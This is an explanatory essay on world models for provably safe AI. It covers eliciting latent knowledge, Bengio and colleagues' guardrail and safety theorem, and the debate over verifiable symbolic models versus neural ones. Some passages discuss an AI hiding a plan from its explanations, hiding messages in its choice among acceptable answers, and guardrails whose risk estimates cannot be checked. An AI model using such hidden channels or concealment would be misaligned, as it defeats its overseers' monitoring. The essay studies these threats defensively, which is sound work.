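Suppose a network learns from operators' notes and someone asks it whether the tank overflowed. It could answer by working out what happened to the water or by predicting what an operator would write. If the operators were right in every training example, both methods give the same answers there, so the training data don't determine which one the network learns. The answers differ when an operator is mistaken or lying. Getting a model to report what it represents about the world, rather than what people would say, is called eliciting latent knowledge, a problem Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that well-calibrated probabilities don't solve it, since a network can be perfectly calibrated about what people write.

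They reply by treating the truth of a claim as a possible cause of someone making it. The 2026 paper turns this into a rule that the training data must mark claims and facts differently. Only direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements may be written in the form for facts. Most other text becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time. When the Explainer processes such a record, it must include the claim itself among its statements. If an operator wrote "no overflow", the Predictor therefore has to estimate separately whether there was an overflow. Users then ask their questions in the form for facts.

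This helps because the network no longer has to guess which kind of question a sentence expresses. But the marking doesn't show how far to trust the source. Suppose the notes report an overflow on 1% of days. The tank may have overflowed on 1% of days and the operator reported every overflow, or it may have overflowed on 10% of days and the operator reported only a tenth of them. The notes alone can't distinguish these explanations, so a broad prior leaves some weight on both. Separating them requires data from an independent source, such as someone in the street.

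Faulty measurements can also introduce errors. If the gauge sticks at 2 after the level changes, and "the level is 2" is recorded as a fact, the system conditions on a false statement as if it were true. Recording "the gauge showed 2" would be safer. Bengio and colleagues accept that the marking may contain rare errors and recommend checking the quality of the data. They specify what the marking process must achieve but don't give a complete method.

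They also say the problem of eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved. The network may represent something that never appears in the Explainer's statements, either because it can't be put into words or because the network doesn't reveal it. They argue that a hidden plan would have to show up in the explanations or cause a pattern of wrong answers. Training penalises wrong answers, and their safety theorem is meant to cover what the penalty doesn't remove.

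### Readable hypotheses that don't fix the predictions

Experiments with a simpler system show how readable statements can influence a network without determining what it predicts. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to predict events in a text game where players water seeds to grow plants, then feed the plants to young animals to make them grow. A second language model wrote English hypotheses about the game, which the researchers added to the first model's prompt. The system tended to keep hypotheses that led the first model to assign a higher probability to the observed events. In one version, a learning agent explored the game and earned rewards for finding events that the first model predicted badly.

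The researchers then measured how often the correct outcome was among the model's three most probable ones. They repeated the test after rewording the game's descriptions.

| Method | Picking up one object | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 100% (new wording: 85%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Hypotheses from data like the test | 94% (46%) | 94% (0%) | 25% (0%) | 46% (0%) |
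| Hypotheses from the exploring agent's data | 67% (30%) | 74% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 29% (0%) |
| Further training, no hypotheses | 100% (24%) | 100% (7%) | 100% (21%) | 100% (67%) |

With the original wording, the hypotheses greatly improved predictions about growing plants but worsened predictions about picking up objects. With the new wording, the improvement for growing things disappeared. A person who has learned that water makes seeds grow would still expect water to work when the game describes the seed differently. Some hypotheses contained examples in the old wording, which may partly explain the failure. Further training gave perfect results in the original game, but accuracy also fell sharply with the new wording.

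The hypotheses also raised the probabilities of both right and wrong outcomes, though we would expect a correct rule to make the wrong ones less probable. Levy and colleagues were looking for hypotheses that improved the model's predictions, whether or not they were true, and some mentioned objects that didn't exist in the game. Here the prompt is readable, but the world model includes both the prompt and the network that responds to it.

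The evidence comes from one small language model and one simple game, with only three test cases for growing large animals. The hypotheses also didn't change the language model, whereas Scientist AI's training would penalise answers that don't fit the Predictor's own statements. A developer could check whether that training works by changing a statement and seeing whether the answer moves as a reader would expect. If the condition is that the pump raises the level in 40% of hours, the Predictor should return a probability of about 0.256 for an overflow within three hours. If the figure is changed to 20%, it should return about 0.08.

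### The guardrail

In the 2026 design, ordinary code decides whether to release a prediction. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a stated harm if the system releases the prediction and if it withholds it, and compares the two on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

```
added_risk = max(0, log_odds(harm_if_released)
                  - log_odds(harm_if_withheld))
if added_risk >= alpha:
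    return "noprediction"
return prediction
```

Suppose releasing advice about the pump raises the probability of a flood from 0.08 to 0.256. The odds roughly quadruple, so the log-odds rise by 1.38. With a threshold of 1, the code withholds the advice. If the advice instead raises the probability from 0.256 to 0.27, the log-odds rise by only 0.07 and the code releases the advice, because the rule depends only on the added risk. Bengio and colleagues note that the rule assumes withholding an answer is the safe default.

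As in the exploding bandit game, small risks can build up. If the probability of harm starts at 0.01 and 100 releases each add 0.05 to the log-odds, the probability could reach about 0.6. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but they leave open how to divide that limit among individual releases.

The paper requires the rules in this code to be explicit and audited, and an engineer can easily check the lines above. But both probabilities come from the Predictor, which she can't read. She can confirm that the code withholds every prediction whose estimated added risk is too high, but not that the estimates are right.

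### What the theorem assumes

The safety theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if, compared with never answering, using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the stated harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment. The exact posterior determines the size of that increase.

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are still random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. The theorem says that at every step of training,

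P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>.

Suppose that in every band, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous before training, and training raises that share by at most a factor of 100. Then the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. The proof applies both limits in each band and averages over the bands. If training could raise the share a millionfold, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

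| Premise | Support in the paper | Meaning of "explicit" it needs |
|---|---|---|
| C<sub>bad</sub> is finite, and small enough to be useful | No part of training rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers | None |
| R<sub>shell</sub> is small | Causing the harm takes many coordinated errors | None |
| The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | Someone must assume it or check it for each deployment | None if assumed; event probabilities if checked |

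The proof requires only that there is a limit on how much training raises the share of dangerous Predictors, and that training doesn't reach Predictors that had no chance of appearing before it. If someone replaced every statement with an unreadable code number and changed nothing else, the proof would still work. It also doesn't rely on causal programs or on anyone being able to calculate the posterior. The guardrail, however, needs estimated event probabilities, and the people who choose the harm and audit the code need to be able to read them.

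The theorem also can't make up for missing facts. If neither the data nor the prior contains information about the old overflow pipe, the posterior probability of a flood may be 0.08 when the true probability is 0.362. A Predictor that matches this posterior perfectly won't count as dangerous. The 2024 bound had a different limitation, since it could bound the true probability of harm only if the true theory was among the candidates.

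To explain why dangerous Predictors should be rare, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments about each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

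But one misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 interprets "the user is getting worse" as "the user says they are getting worse", it may misjudge every user who hides their distress. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be close to one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misreading could be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare because it would conflict with paraphrases and other evidence. The size of R<sub>shell</sub> therefore depends partly on how the network interprets statements, although this does not appear in the proof.

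They say that neither C<sub>bad</sub> nor R<sub>shell</sub> can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous Predictors, and finding many would show that R<sub>shell</sub> isn't small. Finding none would be weaker evidence. As with simulated runs, researchers would need to check about 3 million randomly chosen Predictors from a band, and find none dangerous, to be 95% confident that the dangerous share is below one in a million. They would also have to decide whether each Predictor was dangerous, and the definition of "dangerous" relies on the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a realistic system.

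## Finding the change of meaning in arguments over neural and hand-built models

People who disagree about whether a world model should be a neural network or a program often use the terms "interpretable", "auditable" and "black box". Each term can correspond to more than one meaning of "explicit", so someone can show that a model is explicit in one sense and then draw a conclusion that requires another. The six arguments below contain this shift, at least in their common forms. Most can be repaired by replacing a premise or narrowing the conclusion.

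### "People can read the program, so we can verify it"

Schwoebel and colleagues make a version of this argument when they compare their programs with neural networks. Researchers have found that the world model implied by a network's predictions is often incoherent. For example, a network might predict different things for a tank at level 2 depending on whether the water rose or fell to reach it, even if only the level matters. Schwoebel and colleagues write that their model is a human-readable program, so "coherence is a property you check, not one you infer".

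The conclusion is right because the program takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so its output doesn't depend on how the state came about. Whether people can read the program isn't the reason, since the long obscure program has the same property, and nobody can verify the operator's handbook even though it is easy to read.

Even a short program with exact rules can be very hard to verify:

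```
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
```

This code halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it stops. The rule is easy to follow, but mathematicians have failed for more than eighty years to prove that the code stops for every positive whole number.

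We can repair the argument by replacing "people can read the program" with "the program's rules have a defined mathematical meaning". The argument then shows that a proof tool can take the program as input, but not that the tool will find a proof.

### "The model is explicit, so auditors can check it"

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach she helped to develop. She says many versions of it make the safety specification "fully explicit and auditable by different humans". She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, which trains a language model on a written list of principles, because it isn't clear how those principles affect the trained model's behaviour.

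A good reason to write a specification down is that a regulator, a developer and a resident of the street can all point to the same line and know that the verifier uses it. With a list of training principles, they could agree on every word and still not know what the trained model would do.

The specification is explicit because its text determines what the verifier checks, but it is auditable only if people can find its faults. The developer has to show that separately, for example by testing whether people find planted faults. Ammann also suggests helping auditors by having narrow AI systems generate surprising implications of a specification. For the tank, one might report that the water can stay at level 2 all day without reaching the street. An engineer who remembers the old overflow pipe would probably be quicker to object to that sentence than to notice `level=3` in the code, though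 she would still depend on the system to pick a revealing example.

A proposal from AI safety forums also moves from "explicit" to "auditable". It would require an agent's world model to be an explicit combination of natural language, equations and executable code, while a language model does the planning. Only the parts inside the language model would then be hard to inspect.

Suppose this world model contains an equation for the flow into the tank, a program that updates the level, and the sentence "the pump struggles in heavy rain". A proof tool can use the equation and the program, but the language model has to turn the sentence into a lower flow, and nobody can tell from the sentence how much lower. Part of the world model is therefore inside the language model, although people can read every file. The developer could fix this by taking all predictions from the code and equations and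 using sentences only as comments.

A stricter plan would use AI systems to help people build a readable world model, discard those systems, and then create a new agent that knows the world only through that model. The new agent would not know anything the builders had left out of the model.

Critics expect a world model to become less efficient the more strictly developers force it to be readable. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* claims that useful levels of sparsity (keeping most of a network at zero to make it easier to interpret) make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The post is even more pessimistic about searching for symbolic programs. These are rough claims about training methods, and they don't apply to a model that people write by hand for a small plant.

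### "The network gives exact probabilities, so it is explicit enough for a guarantee"

Texts that make this argument outright are hard to find, but there is a good case for it. An autoregressive network gives the exact probability of any sequence of events, which many hand-written simulators can't do.

A guarantee usually limits the probability of an event, but the developer has used the probability of a single course of events in its place. To repair the argument, she has to say how she will get the event's probability from the probabilities of single courses, whether by an exact sum, by sampling or with a proof tool.

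The nearest published discussion may be Ammann's ranking of guarantees. She distinguishes a proven bound on a probability from a proof that an estimate would approach a correct bound with unlimited computation. The second kind is weaker because the computation may not yet have found an important possibility. If it has found only the first pump theory, it returns an overflow probability of 0.08, and more hours of computing may only make that figure more precise. Once it finds the other theory, the estimate rises to 0.171.

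Ammann adds that such an estimate at least becomes steadily more trustworthy with more computation. A proof of convergence doesn't establish steady improvement, because the computation might find a harmless theory before a dangerous one, and the estimate could then move away from the correct value before approaching it.

The network's exact probabilities are enough to compare theories against a complete log, because the log records only one course of events.

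### "A huge program is as unreadable as a network, so symbolic form gains nothing"

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the best support for the premise, though it makes no claim about proofs. It considers a small causal graph in which the season affects both the rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The labels make the graph look easy to interpret, but the mathematics doesn't use them. With different labels, the same graph could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

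If someone replaced the labels with random strings, the model would work as before, but a reader wouldn't know what it was about. The post argues that interpreting a model means connecting its variables to things in the world. It says we are no better at checking that a node labelled "tree" represents trees than at checking that a neuron does.

Suppose someone renames `level` to `v17` throughout the tank's PRISM model and its specification. Every entry in the certificate still passes, and the bound is still 0.08. The engineer can no longer tell that `v17=3` means an overflow, but the rules have the same mathematical meaning as before. The mistake in the argument is to infer from the loss of readability that symbolic form has no other use.

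A commenter on the post accepts its main point but considers the title too strong. A probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but people probably can't interpret either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

In a later forum exchange, a critic of the post gave the example of a network that does modular arithmetic, such as adding hours on a clock, by means of Fourier transforms. In a simplified form, the network treats each hour as an angle and picks the answer whose wave fits best. Someone could write both methods in Python:

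```
def add_hours(a, b):
    return (a + b) % 12

def add_hours_with_waves(a, b):
    return max(range(12),
               key=lambda c: cos(2*pi*(a + b - c)/12))
```

Given 9 and 5, both programs return 2. The critic argued that people find the network's method harder to understand than the obvious one, even when both are written in the same language. Both programs are symbolic, and a computer can show that they agree by trying all 144 pairs of hours. The example shows that readability depends on the method as well as the notation.

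The critic's opponent replied that real tasks need many unlabelled parameters, while the obvious program has none. A fairer comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and a 5-million-line program with a million meaningless variable names. The opponent thought the program would be only slightly easier to understand. Reading it once would take about seven working years at ten seconds a line, so the opponent is probably right about human auditors.

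The critic answered that proofs are easier for code. The opponent doubted that anyone could prove something useful about an advanced AI's effects, because the proof system won't contain the real world. This is a serious objection, but it concerns faithfulness and applies to neural world models too. It doesn't undermine the critic's claim that proofs are easier for a program than for a network.

The gain depends on the size of the program. Ammann mentions seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. The kernel had roughly 9,000 lines of C when its developers first verified it, and the proof took about 200,000 lines. A program of 5 million lines would be more than 500 times as long as the kernel. The argument is therefore right that a huge program may be unreadable. It may also be infeasible to prove such a program correct, but that claim needs its own evidence.

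### "Networks are black boxes, so we can prove nothing about them"

People call a network a black box when they can't make sense of its weights. But a proof tool can establish a bound without anyone understanding the weights, as it did with the bound of 0.0882 for the tank network. People who make the argument in this form confuse human readability with a defined mathematical meaning.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives better reasons for a similar conclusion in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained a widely used tool for testing software and is not against formal verification. He calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about" because even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He also objects to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers.

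Rounding can change the result. In the 16-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A proof using real numbers could show that a counter reaches 3,000, while the actual counter would stop at 2,048. Hatfield-Dodds says that conclusions based on this simplification are completely irrelevant. That seems too strong, because a proof can include a bound on the rounding error.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answered him in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He agreed that verifying transformers directly probably isn't practical, although tools can verify simpler networks. He proposed the same solution as the paper, a gatekeeper that lets an AI system's answer through only if it comes with a valid proof that the answer meets the specification.

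This reply works if the network only proposes the pump settings. If a network is also the world model, a proof that the settings are safe has to cover that network's predictions, which raises the same difficulty again. The remaining argument is that current tools can't prove much about large networks, which is a reason not to rest a strict proof on a large neural world model yet.

### Extracting a program from the network

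In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. Instead, a network would learn how to do a task, and AI would turn what the network had learned into code. A person would write the formal specification, and AI would write a proof that the code meets it. The code and proof might be too long to read, but Tegmark says a program that checks the proof needs only 300 lines of Python.

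Researchers have tested parts of this plan separately. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted programs from small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each item to the next. For binary addition, the method works as follows:

1. Search for a very small network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
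3. Group the hidden states. For addition, about 10,000 recorded states form four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry.
4. Write a table of how each input moves the network between clusters, then look for a short formula that fits the table and write it in Python.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, working only from examples, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that the extraction method solved. The extracted programs came from what the networks had learned, not from code written by people. But the tasks were simple. Each turned one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into another list, and the researchers had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn. A task counted as solved when the program passed all the tests, without a proof that it was correct. In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes such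 a proof for addition, written in the verification language Dafny, which shows that the extracted program correctly adds any two numbers.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models write verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and used the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages from failed ones.

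| Task | What the language model receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prove existing Dafny code correct | Specification and code | 96%, up from 68% a year earlier |
| Write and prove Dafny code | Specification | 82% |
| Write and prove Rust code with Verus | Specification | 44% |
| Write and prove Lean code | Specification | 27% |

These results date from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. None of the results involves extracting anything from a trained network. Yet the summary published with Tegmark's talk describes a proposal to extract a network's knowledge into verified code, "achieving 96% verification success requiring only 300 lines of Python". The 96% comes from a task where the code already existed, and 300 lines is the length of a proof checker.

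The highest success rates also came from languages without a small checker. In the earlier talk, Tegmark refers to a 350-line checker for proofs in a language called Metamath. Dafny and Verus rely on automated solvers, which are much larger programs that users have to trust. A smaller program can check Lean's proofs, but Lean had the lowest success rate. Comparing the languages' success rates is rough, since nearly two thirds of the usable Lean tasks had no counterpart in the other languages.

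The proof shows that the code extracted from the network meets the specification for every input. The code doesn't have to match the network, because only the code will run. If the extraction goes wrong, the proof either fails or still holds for the deployed code.

People still have to read the specification and every definition it uses. One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists. Their definition puts the ones digit first, so the list 1, 1, 0 means 3. A reader who assumed the usual order would take it for 6. When the researchers inspected a sample of translated specifications, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. If a specification requires only that the tank never overflow, for example, a program that keeps it empty will pass. The researchers also had to screen the answers for tricks that bypass the proof.

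**What extraction loses.** Tegmark compares the network to a person, who can put only a modest fraction of what they know into code. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence. If the extracted program leaves out the pump's weakness in heavy rain, the proof will reveal the gap only if the specification covers it. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to remain better than explicit software at some tasks, which would give developers a reason to deploy networks anyway.

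A proof can show that an extracted tank model calculates overflow probabilities correctly from a rise probability of 0.2, but only measurements can support the 0.2. Tegmark says in the earlier talk that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, not algorithms. He would separate the two and prove things about the algorithms. Much of what makes a world model faithful would then be in the facts, which someone would have to check another way.

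### "The world is too complex to write down, so symbolic models are ruled out"

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. He argues that even with complete rules, we couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough to get strong guarantees about the real world.

This is a strong objection to any claim that a symbolic model describes the world completely, but a symbolic model doesn't have to be complete. It can specify that the temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving the exact value. Ammann argues that a guarantee needs a model whose statements are true, and that such a model can leave a lot unspecified, including many of the starting conditions. A neural network doesn't avoid the problem, since it can't supply facts that neither its data nor its training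 provides.

DNA synthesis is one of the disputed examples. Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a machine to prove each DNA sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This proof would need a model of the machine but not of the human body.

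Ammann proposes a more ambitious check for viruses, which would test every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter. She accepts that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. The check is sound only if it covers every way a virus can enter a cell. Dengue virus can enter some cells while attached to antibodies from an earlier infection, so a check limited to pairs of viral and cell-surface proteins could miss that route.

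A model can also allow so many outcomes that it is useless. Suppose the tank model allows the water to move from any level to any other within an hour. The model is true of the real tank, but no pump setting can pass, because an overflow is always possible in the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the approach will face this problem in practice. In the comments on Ammann's response, he calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. Another commenter replies that this is unfair to research that was then less than two years old. ARIA's later decision to start with cybersecurity doesn't settle whether such models are feasible, because a firewall needs few assumptions about the world.

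Ammann also accepts limits, and thinks the approach suits subjects that science understands well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. But she wants it to handle AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology, and one commenter asks how anyone would write a sound model of that. If the answer is to use such systems only for tasks with formal specifications, the commenter asks how much economically valuable work would remain.

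The argument therefore has to be made separately for each domain. It succeeds where nobody can write a model that is both true and precise enough for any useful action to be approved.

### Other objections to model-based guarantees

Dickson writes that supporters of the approach believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%. Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may include a probability of harm. A valid proof that the tank overflows with probability at most 0.1 establishes that bound for the model with certainty, but it still allows an overflow in one run out of ten. "Guarantee" can therefore refer to the certainty of the proof or to the safety of the tank.

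Hatfield-Dodds says that monitoring a running system would be pointless if we believed we had a guarantee. That would be true if the guarantee were unconditional, but the proof assumes that the model is right, and a monitor can partly check that assumption.

Critics also expect proofs to cover only short periods. Ammann proposes a system with two controllers, an advanced one and a cautious backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the next step or two. If the backup can prevent an overflow when the water is at level 1 but not at level 2, it must take over before the water can reach level 2. This shortens the proof about the advanced controller, but still requires a reliable model of what the backup can do.

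An AI system might also hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 pump schedules meet the specification, its choice can carry 10 bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one answer is correct, so that the system can only give that answer or refuse. Each response then carries at most one bit, though 1,000 requests could still carry 1,000 bits. Where several answers are acceptable, she would limit how much information the choice can carry.

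Finally, Dickson asks how we would know that the real machine matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty transistor or secret backdoor. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. She accepts that people must then be able to trust the hardware, so this is another question of faithfulness, about the machine instead of its surroundings.

### Signs that a meaning has changed

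- **"Readable" becomes "verifiable".** "Would the proof still work if every variable had a random name?"
- **"Published" or "explicit" becomes "audited".** "How many planted faults did the auditors find, and in how many hours?"
- **"Exact probability" becomes "bound on harm".** "Is that the probability of one course of events or of all those that end in harm?"
- **"Black box" becomes "unprovable".** "Which property did the proof tool fail to prove, and on how large a network?"
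- **"Verified" appears without an object.** "Which specification does the code meet, and who has read it?"
- **"Incomplete" becomes "useless", but only for symbolic models.** "Would a neural network know the missing facts?"
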